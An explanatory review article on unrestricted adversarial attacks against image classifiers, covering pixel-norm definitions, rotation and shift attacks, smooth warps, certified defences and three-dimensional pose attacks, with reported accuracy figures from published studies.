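# Rotation, texture and fully synthesised images as unrestricted adversarial attacks on image classifiers

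## What counts as an adversarial example, with and without a pixel limit

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "stop sign" or the digit 7. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has made or chosen so that the classifier mislabels it while people still recognise what it shows. The subject drew wide attention after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a strong classifier labelled correctly and changed its answers by altering the pixels so slightly that people usually could not see a difference.

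Most research on adversarial examples sets a pixel limit, a numerical cap on how far the attack image may lie from the original. Unrestricted adversarial attacks drop that cap. The attacker may rotate the picture, photograph the object from an odd angle, change its surface texture, or use a generative model to create an image from scratch. The resulting image can differ from the original in nearly every pixel, or have no original at all, and its content can still be clear to a person.

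### The standard attack

An image is a list of numbers *x*, one for each colour value of each pixel. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step is 1/255. The classifier computes a probability for each class, and its answer f(x) is the class with the highest probability. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network, with weights θ, classifies image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

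Unlike training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss, an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts the image x to raise the loss. The attack mainly uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack in the form that most later work uses. Around a correctly classified image x they define a set S of permitted changes δ, and the attacker looks for the worst of them:

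maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

They let S contain every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no single value may change by more than ε. Other work uses the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images, or ℓ0, the number of pixels that differ. In the benchmarks that *VanillaBench* (2026) covers, the ℓ∞ limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

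Projected gradient descent searches this small ball step by step. It starts from a random point inside the ball and computes the gradient there. It then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Finally it pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, along with any value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and begins again:

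xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for the pulling back. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 inside a limit of 8/255 for training. Four steps in one direction carry a value from its original level to the limit.

Early explanations of why such small changes suffice were based on the near-linearity of deep networks, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. If a classifier's score is w·x + b, moving each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so these small changes can add up to a large change in the score.

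Researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to return a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs, which is enough for methods such as *Square Attack* (2019), a random search that does not use gradients. They can also rely on transfer, since an image made to fool one classifier often fools another.

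One of the two main defences is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, choosing parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% against AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks, with a network that classified about 94% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training remains among the most widely used defences, according to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), but *VanillaBench* finds that adversarially trained networks are substantially less accurate on clean images, even when compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture.

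Figures of this sort show only that a particular search failed. A better search may succeed, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. A certified defence, such as randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, removes this doubt with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the answer on a given input. The proof covers only that set, so a certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 does not apply to the same image rotated by 20 degrees.

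### Two definitions, one inside the other

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes attacks with a pixel limit from attacks without one by defining two sets of images. An oracle o, which stands in for human judgement, gives the true label of any image in its domain O. That domain should contain all the images that look realistic to people. The classifier f returns a label for any image, including static. T is a set of labelled test images.

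Their first set contains the perturbation-based adversarial examples:

A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

In words, x lies within ε of a test image x′ that the classifier gets right; x and x′ have the same true label; and the classifier gets x wrong. The second set contains the unrestricted adversarial examples:

A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Every member of A_p also belongs to A_u. If x is in A_p, then x is in O and the chain of equalities ends with o(x) ≠ f(x), and these are the only two conditions for A_u. The reverse does not hold. Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a new one in a different font and a smaller size. Drivers still read it as a stop sign. If the classifier does not, a photograph of it belongs to A_u even if no test photograph is close to it in pixel values.

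The second set also includes ordinary, unaltered photographs that the classifier happens to get wrong. Gilmer and colleagues prefer to define an adversarial example by intent, as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. In practice the two definitions are similar, since an attacker who searches through ordinary photographs for a failure has also chosen the input on purpose.

### What the pixel limit was for

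Both of Song and colleagues' sets refer to o(x), the true label of the attack image, which depends on human judgement that an attack program cannot access. With a pixel limit, the program doesn't need that judgement, because x differs too little from the labelled test image x′ to have a different label. The program can then make and score large numbers of attack images without anyone looking at them.

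This convenience explains much of why the pixel limit has lasted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but defends it because a precise statement of what the attacker may do yields measures of robustness that researchers can in principle compute. The certificates depend on that precision too. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that without the norm, it is difficult to compare attacks fairly and unclear how even to define a provable defence.

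Two images that are close in pixels don't always have the same label, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, whose predictions were certified not to change for 87% of the test images within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. Staying inside that limit, they altered digits by hand until people read them as different digits. The network mostly kept its original predictions, as certified, so its predictions matched the human labels on only 12% of the altered images.

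A limit of 0.4 is very loose, but even at 8/255 attacks can change what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 review the 2,629 CIFAR-10 attack images that fooled their best network. The reviewers judged 727 of them invalid, either because no clear object remained or because the image now seemed to show another class. Three people are a small panel, and attacks on unusually robust networks may be especially likely to produce such images. Still, an image that has really become a picture of something else should not count as a classifier's mistake. The limit also does not ensure that people miss the change. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers picked out altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

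The opposite failure matters more for unrestricted attacks: images that look alike to people can lie very far apart in pixel distance. Take a picture made of alternating black and white columns, one pixel wide. Along any row the values run

0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 …

Shift the picture one pixel to the left, letting the pattern continue at the edge, and the same row reads

1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 …

If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted by one pixel across the stripes, a person sees the same stripes. But every pixel value changes by 1, the largest change possible, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. For a colour picture of CIFAR-10's size, the ℓ2 distance is √3072, or about 55, against a common limit of 0.5. A uniformly grey picture shifted in the same way does not change at all. The norm here measures the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which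 has little to do with how far the picture moved.

The stripes are an extreme case, but ordinary photographs have the same problem. Because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change, one sharp edge, with neighbouring values more than 8/255 apart, is enough to put a one-pixel shift outside the limit. Gilmer and colleagues note that, for most images, such a shift is subtle to a person but large in any of these norms. Loosening the limit does not help, because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 allows any image to be replaced by a blank mid-grey rectangle, since no value between 0 and 1 is further than 0.5 from the middle. A limit of 1 allows every possible image.

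A distance that solved the problem would place any two images of the same class closer together than any two images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself. With that distance, one could label any new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, without needing the classifier.

### Two senses of "unrestricted"

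Writers use "unrestricted" in two senses. In the wide sense, an unrestricted attack has no pixel limit, though it may have other limits. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) lets the attacker rotate an image by at most 30 degrees and shift it by at most about 10% of its width or height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The pixel distances can be very large, but three numbers (one angle and two shifts) describe the whole attack, so the set of permitted changes is small enough to search on a grid. As with a pixel limit, nobody relabels the results. The small ranges are meant to keep each image visually similar to its original.

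In the strict sense, the only condition on the image is that people agree on its true label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest based on this definition. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any image. An attacker wins if every human judge calls the image an unambiguous bird and the model calls it a bicycle, or the reverse. Song and colleagues' set A_u is nearly the same, and *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses the term for any image that people and the classifier label differently.

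More recent usage has moved back towards the wide sense, with an added requirement. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that the term was used loosely and proposed a formal definition with three conditions. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must misclassify it, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must stay within a small tolerance of their rating for the originals. The first and third conditions need an original for comparison, so the definition leaves out images that a generator makes from scratch, and the paper explicitly excludes them. The third would probably also rule out many of Engstrom and colleagues' rotated images, because they fill the empty corners with black.

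These differences change what a success rate means. An attack that fools a classifier on 90% of images under Brown and colleagues' rule may fail Fazlija and colleagues' test on most of them, because an image can be obviously fake and still clearly show a bicycle. Whether an attacker has a reason to hide the alteration depends on the setting. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change no human could detect, and found no compelling example.

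### Three families of attack

Attacks without a pixel limit fall into three broad families, which differ in what the attacker may change, what the result is compared with, and who decides the true label.

In the first family, the attacker rotates and shifts a finished picture, or changes the pose of a three-dimensional object, meaning its position and orientation relative to the camera. The result is compared with the upright picture or the familiar view and usually keeps the same label, on the assumption that a turned object is still the same object.

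The second family of attacks changes surfaces. An attacker may paint a new pattern onto an object, or alter a photograph's colours and texture while keeping its shapes. There is still an original image, but the change may be obvious, so whether people accept the result as natural is a separate question.

The third family produces the whole image with a generator, a model that turns random numbers, and often a class name or text, into a picture. When the attacker starts from random numbers alone, there is no original image whose label could carry over. Asking the generator for a 3 is some evidence that the result shows a 3, but generators make mistakes, so Song and colleagues paid online workers to label the images theirs produced.

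## Rotating and shifting the whole picture

The simplest attack in the first family rotates a finished picture and shifts it within its frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested it on ordinary classifiers of the late 2010s, so their figures describe models of that period. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and two residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which were a standard design for classifying photographs at the time.

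### An angle and two shifts

The attacker chooses an angle θ and two shifts, δu across and δv down. If the centre of the picture is the point (0, 0), a pixel at position (u, v) moves to (u′, v′):

```
[ u′ ]   [ cos θ   −sin θ ] [ u ]   [ δu ]
[ v′ ] = [ sin θ    cos θ ] [ v ] + [ δv ]
```

The largest permitted rotation, 30 degrees, moves the edges of a picture much further than the largest permitted shift, about 10% of the picture's size, but leaves the middle almost in place. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a 30-degree rotation moves a pixel at the right-hand edge from (16, 0), measured from the centre, to about (13.9, 8). That is a distance of roughly 8 pixels, while the largest permitted shift is 3 pixels in each direction.

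The new positions rarely fall on whole pixels, so the program uses bilinear interpolation. For each pixel of the new picture it finds the matching point in the old one and averages the four pixels around that point, giving the closest pixel the most weight. If the point lies 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way down between four pixels, the two upper pixels have weights 0.28 and 0.12 and the two lower ones 0.42 and 0.18. The averaging blurs the picture a little. Where the old picture has no matching point, as in the corners, the program fills in black.

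### Three ways to search

The attacker looks for the rotation angle and shifts that maximise the classifier's loss. Engstrom and colleagues compared three search methods.

The first method uses gradients, as projected gradient descent does for pixel changes. Because bilinear interpolation is differentiable, the attacker can compute how the loss changes with the angle and with each shift. The search starts from a random angle and shifts, then takes 200 steps in the direction that increases the loss, with each step equal to 1% of the permitted range.

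The second is a grid search over five values for each shift and 31 angles two degrees apart, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings per image. The attack succeeds if any of them produces a wrong answer. Such a search would be infeasible for pixel changes, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and even two choices for each would give 2³⁰⁷² combinations.

The third, called worst-of-10, draws ten settings at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. The grid and the random draws don't need gradients, so a black-box attacker who can submit pictures and read the outputs can use both.

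Accuracy of the standard classifiers, in per cent:

| Pictures shown | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because a setting between two grid points may also fool the classifier. On MNIST, most of the drop in accuracy comes from combining the two movements. Accuracy was 90% with shifts alone, 71% with rotations alone and 26% with both. On the photographs, rotation alone causes most of the drop. Accuracy was 25% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on ImageNet with rotations alone, compared with 66% and 60% with shifts alone.

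On both sets of photographs, 200 steps of gradient search did only about as much damage as a single random rotation and shift. By contrast, gradient methods reliably come close to the worst case when the attack is limited in how much it can change the pixels.

To see why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few images against the angle and the left-right shift. The surface had many separate peaks, most of them low, and a search that follows the gradient stops at the nearest one. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. A search over only three numbers has few ways around a low peak, whereas a pixel attack can move in thousands of directions. The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered, so a network may misread a picture at one angle, read it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misread it again.

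The success of random tries depends only on how much of this surface lies above the point of failure, not on its shape. If 20% of settings fool the classifier on a given picture, ten independent tries all miss with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the attack succeeds 89% of the time. The success rate drops to 40% if 5% of settings fool the classifier, and to just under 10% if 1% do. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small number of fooling settings, but a significant fraction had 20% or more. That explains why ten random tries fool the classifier so often but still succeed much less often than the grid search.

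### Cropping and black corners

Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves black wedges in their place. The classifier might therefore fail because part of the object is missing or because its training images had no black wedges, rather than because of the rotation itself.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on cropping by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no movement could push anything out of view, and training the networks on these padded pictures. Grid search still reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92% to 7% and the ImageNet network's from 74% to 15%, compared with 31% on ImageNet when cropping was possible. Shifts alone reduced ImageNet accuracy to 28%.

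Mirror padding fills the black wedges by reflecting the picture at its border. In one experiment, grid search reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5% with mirror padding and 8% with black wedges, so the errors do not come from the black corners alone.

How the corners are filled does matter once a network has trained on rotated pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black corners kept 60% accuracy against grid search with black corners, but only 41% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored corners kept 54% with mirrored corners and 41% with black ones. Some of the robustness these networks learned therefore depended on the filling used in training. Alternating between the two fillings during training removed most of the difference, leaving 57% for black corners and 53% for mirrored ones.

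### Defending by training and by voting

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random. This nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised accuracy against grid search by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points.

Engstrom and colleagues then adapted adversarial training. Ideally, each training step would use the worst rotation and shift for each picture, but finding it by grid search would make training hundreds of times slower, and gradient search does not find it. They instead used worst-of-10 training, which tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. Training took about six times as long. On ImageNet, the resulting network had 53% accuracy against grid search, compared with 33% for random augmentation,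 and its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at 76%.

Their other defence does not change training. Since a random rotation and shift does much less harm than the worst one, the classifier can make several randomly moved copies of each picture, label each copy, and return the most common label. They limited these copies to 15 degrees of rotation and shifts of 5% of the picture's size.

Accuracy against grid search, in per cent, where training used rotations of up to 30 degrees:

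| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Training with a wider range of rotations, up to 40 degrees, and then voting gave 98% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Voting works only if the network already handles moderate rotation. With the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under attack only from 3% to 8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 80%, because that network often mislabels the copies too. Adversarial training against pixel noise gave no consistent protection against rotation.

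### Finding the smallest movement that works

Earlier studies measured how far one must rotate or shift a given picture before the classifier changes its answer, which requires a single scale that combines degrees of rotation and pixels of shift. Engstrom and colleagues instead set limits on rotation and shift, then tested how many pictures the classifier still got right within those limits.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015) pointed out in *Manitest* that plain pixel distance is not a suitable measure of how far an image has been rotated or shifted. For example, a white bar on a black background can be shifted just far enough that it no longer overlaps its old position, or rotated and moved to the far side of the picture. Both changes give the same ℓ2 distance from the original, although the second movement is clearly larger.

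They measured the length of the journey instead. As a picture moves gradually from its original position to the new one, it changes a little at every moment, and the ℓ2 sizes of these changes add up:

length = ∫₀¹ ‖ dI(t)/dt ‖ dt,

where I(t) is the picture at stage t of the movement. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest such journey. A classifier's invariance score on a picture is the geodesic distance to the nearest version that changes its answer, divided by the ℓ2 norm of the picture itself. A score of 1 means that the changes along the way add up to the size of the original picture.

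Manitest computes the score by searching a grid of transformations in order of increasing distance from the unmoved picture, stopping at the first one that changes the label. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a scattering classifier, which has invariance built in, had error rates of 0.7% and 0.8%. Their scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1, so classifiers with similar accuracy on unaltered pictures may differ in how much movement they tolerate. On CIFAR-10, a three-layer network labelled most pictures correctly, but for pictures with average scores or below, people could hardly see the movement that changed its answer.

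The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the grid search with a gradient method, ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool finds the direction in pixel space that most reduces the correct class's lead over a rival class, keeps only the part that a geometric transformation can produce, and moves the picture slightly that way. It repeats this until the label changes, does the same for several rival classes, and keeps the smallest resulting transformation.

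Engstrom and colleagues doubted that a method of this kind could come close to the true minimum on a surface with so many peaks. Kanbak and colleagues' one relevant check compared ManiFool on MNIST with Manitest, which finds the smallest fooling movement on its own grid. ManiFool's average score was 1.68 against Manitest's 1.54 for shifts, and 1.26 against 1.25 for shifts, rotation and scaling combined, where it took about a tenth of the time. These scores are close, but MNIST has the simplest loss surfaces of the three datasets, and there was no exact answer to compare with on ImageNet.

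ManiFool was also useful for training. After one extra pass through CIFAR-10 with pictures ManiFool had moved, a network's score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass with random movements of similar size raised it only to 1.55.

### Smooth warps

A rotation moves every pixel according to the same formula, but in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) let each pixel move separately. Their attacker chooses a flow field, which gives each pixel of the new picture two numbers, the distances across and down to the point in the original that supplies its value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the attack can adjust 2,048 numbers, compared with three for a rotation and shift.

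With that much freedom an attacker could scramble the picture, so the attack minimises the sum of two terms:

L_adv + τ · L_flow.

L_adv is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class the attacker wants, and it stops falling once the wanted class is ahead. L_flow adds up the differences in movement between all pairs of neighbouring pixels. A low value means that neighbours move together, so the picture bends smoothly. τ, which is 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the weight given to smoothness.

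*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this penalty is zero for a plain shift of any size, because every pixel moves by the same amount in the same direction. Rotations are penalised because turning a picture by θ moves any two adjacent pixels by amounts that differ by 2 sin(θ/2), which is about 0.52 pixels at 30 degrees, and the penalty counts this difference for every pair. The attack's warps tend to be small and concentrated along the edges of the main object.

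Against undefended networks, the warps succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on MNIST and about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had chosen the wrong label in advance. Against networks adversarially trained with a pixel limit, the warps succeeded between 28% and 50% of the time, while two standard pixel attacks succeeded at most 23% of the time. Blurring each picture with a 3 × 3 average restored the correct label for about half of the warped CIFAR-10 pictures, but when the attackers included the blur in their calculations, they again succeeded almost every time.

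Xiao and colleagues also tested realism by showing online workers an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds, then asking which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements on 600 pictures, the workers chose the warped version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. Rigid rotations of up to 30 degrees would be unlikely to pass such a test because, as *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) points out, they are usually large enough to notice. The same paper criticises the warp because its penalty discourages large deformations but sets no maximum, which leaves no agreed strength at which to compare classifiers. For a rigid attack, limits on the angle and shifts set that strength.

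### Certificates for rotation and shift

Grid search can miss an angle between two grid points that fools the classifier. A certificate guarantees that no angle in a given range fools it. Certifying shifts by whole pixels can be simple, because there are finitely many and a program can try them all. Rotations are harder to certify because angles are continuous and rotating an image involves interpolation.

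The proof behind randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies, does not carry over directly to a vote over randomly rotated copies. It would require that rotating a picture twice give the same result as one larger rotation, and Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) explain in *TSS* why it does not. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice interpolates twice and blurs it more than a single turn of 30 degrees, so the rotated copies of the attacked picture differ slightly from those of the original.

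Their solution puts the noise back on the pixels. They rotate the picture to a series of evenly spaced angles and, at each one, take a vote over copies with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the leading class has probability at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the vote cannot change for any picture within an ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The next step is to bound the distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the picture at the nearest sampled angle. If that bound is smaller than the smallest R, and the vote at every sampled angle agrees, no angle in the range can change the answer. To find the bound, the program measures distances at a second, finer set of angles and allows for the fastest change possible between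 them. This step never runs the classifier, so it is cheap. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which removes the question of how to fill the corners.

According to *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020), the 2019 verifier DeepG instead builds a region containing every picture the permitted rotations can produce, and usually others, and then checks that the network gives the same answer throughout. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 71% of test pictures as correctly labelled at every angle up to 10 degrees, against 62.5% for DeepG. For angles up to 30 degrees, they certified 64% and DeepG 11%. On ImageNet, they certified 30% for angles up to 30 degrees.

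The ImageNet certificate is real but brought little practical gain over an ordinary network. Li and colleagues' smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy under the strongest rotation attacks they ran, compared with 37.0% for an undefended one. They certified shifts separately, so their figures do not cover Engstrom and colleagues' attack, which rotates and shifts images at once.

Later work has focused on faster verification and on combinations of transformations. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier ones in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, fast enough to use during training. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) applies its method to large ImageNet networks under rotation, shift and scaling together. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) presented Super-DeepG in *Certified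 geometric robustness*. It tightens the linear bounds behind DeepG and runs on graphics processors, and they report that it outperforms prior work in both precision and speed.

### Newer classifiers

Much larger models, trained on far more pictures, are still sensitive to small movements. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested open-CLIP, trained on about two billion captioned web images, and DINO-v2, which learns from images without labels. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by shifting the picture one pixel, which brought a new strip of the scene into view at one edge. This shift significantly changed the models' internal representation of about 40% of the test images. Some networks are designed to guarantee the same answer when pixels leaving one side re-enter at the other, but the realistic one-pixel shift still fooled them 11% of the time. Shifman and Weiss's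 proposed method brought the rate below 5% for the best models, with a 1% loss of accuracy.

Recent rotation tests measure somewhat different things from those of Engstrom and colleagues. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) measures accuracy on pictures turned in steps of 45 degrees. Its method tries to turn each picture upright before classifying it, using large pretrained models to choose the most typical-looking version. In one comparison, training with random rotations gave 72.0% accuracy on the turned pictures, the new method gave 72.1%, and the two together gave 73.2%. *RotBench* (2025) tests whether models that take both images and text can tell how far a picture has been turned. A model might fail this test and still name the object. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*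 (2026), a small study, tested Google's Gemma-3 on portraits and other pictures at six fixed angles and found cases in which the model described a different scene after the picture was turned.

None of these three tests searches for the worst angle for each picture. A classifier that averages 72% accuracy over eight fixed angles may be right at all eight for far fewer than 72% of the pictures, if it fails on different pictures at different angles.

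## Changing the viewpoint of a three-dimensional object

Turning a three-dimensional object changes which parts of it are visible to the camera, whereas rotating a finished picture only moves what the camera has already recorded. When a bus that faced the camera turns sideways, its windscreen disappears, a long row of windows comes into view, and its outline changes from a near-square to a long rectangle. If the bus rolls over, a new photograph shows its underside, which no rotation of the first photograph could produce.

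To search through such views, an attacker needs the object itself or a three-dimensional model that a program can draw from any side.

### Six pose parameters

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a renderer, a program that turns a three-dimensional model into a picture. Each of their models was a mesh of triangles with a colour pattern wrapped around it. Six numbers set its pose: three shifts, which move it sideways, up or down, and nearer or further away, and three angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tips it to the side. The renderer moves every corner point v of the mesh to

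v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + T,

where the three R are rotation matrices and T holds the three shifts. The object's shape and surface, the lighting, the camera and the background stay fixed. The attacker then looks for the pose w that maximises p_t(render(w)), the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong class t.

Standard renderers do not supply gradients for this search, because whether a triangle covers a pixel is an abrupt yes or no. Alcorn and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. The first estimates each slope by finite differences, rendering the object with one parameter slightly raised and again with it slightly lowered:

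∂L/∂wᵢ ≈ [ L(wᵢ + h/2) − L(wᵢ − h/2) ] / h, with h = 0.001.

They stored each angle as a cosine and a sine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree have similar values. This gives nine parameters and requires 18 renderings per step. The second method uses a differentiable renderer, which smooths the abrupt decisions in rendering so that gradients can pass through it, but somewhat reduces picture quality. Their baseline was a random search that tried ten poses at each of 30 distances and then concentrated on the most promising distances.

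All three searches started from the best pose in a random sample and ran for 100 steps. For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often. Finite differences reached the target label in a median of 92% of trials, random search in 78% and the differentiable renderer in 32%. The differentiable renderer's result is not directly comparable because its lighting and rendering were slightly different. Finite differences used many more renderings per step than random search, which may explain part of their lead. Still, gradients were more useful here than for the two-dimensional rotations studied by Engstrom and colleagues.

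### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognised with high confidence. Twenty were vehicles, and the others included a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. The team placed each object on a plain grey background.

To check the 3D models, the researchers rendered each one from 12 directions at three distances, all views common in ImageNet. Inception-v3 labelled 83% of these images correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs. The score is high partly because 3D models that were difficult for the classifier had already been excluded.

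They then drew three million random poses per object, a million under each of three lighting settings, with all three angles unrestricted. Median accuracy across objects was 3.09%. Accuracy was 0.3% for the jeep, 3.5% for the school bus, 26% for the street sign and 50% for the umbrella. Lighting made little difference. The wrong answers covered 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classifier was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a typical top probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 for correct answers.

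A second test started from random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8.0 degrees of pitch, 9.2 degrees of roll or 10.3 degrees of yaw. Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error. Many of the starting poses probably lay near the edge of a small range of poses that the classifier got right, so the result does not mean that a bus seen from the front becomes unrecognisable after a turn of 8 degrees.

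The fooling poses also transferred to other networks. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a probability of at least 0.9. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled a median of 99.9% of them, and the residual network ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of transfer, because in a separate experiment AlexNet also mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of the same objects.

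The evidence from YOLOv3, which finds and names objects within a scene, is stronger because it includes a comparison. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the fooling poses for 13 objects that it normally recognises well, but on only 19% of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence.

### How many of these pictures could a person label?

The 3% figure depends heavily on the range of poses. Alcorn and colleagues drew the object's depth uniformly from a range of 28 units. In the settings they matched to this range for the differentiable renderer, the object was between 2 and 30 units from the camera. An object that fills the frame's width at 4 units takes up only 13% of it at 30 units, or about 40 of the 299 pixels across Inception-v3's input. Half of the draws would lie beyond 16 units, where the object covers at most a sixteenth of the area it covers at 4. At 2 units, only part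 of the object fits in the frame. The object's centre could also lie at the edge of the frame, which would cut off half of the object.

If the range had extended to 300 units, both people and classifiers would have failed on most of the pictures, and the median accuracy would have dropped towards zero without any change in the classifier. Alcorn and colleagues did not report human labels for the random poses, so we cannot tell how many of the 97% are adversarial examples, meaning that people would still label them correctly.

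Their other two results suggest that distance alone does not explain the failures. They repeated the random search with balls, which look much the same from every side. Over the same range of distances, Inception-v3 mislabelled only 4% to 5% of the poses for three footballs. It mislabelled nearly half of the poses for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, but its guess was often reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. They also held 15 four-wheeled vehicles at a fixed, close distance in the centre of the frame and varied only pitch and roll. At 83% of the sampled poses, the classifier mislabelled all 15.

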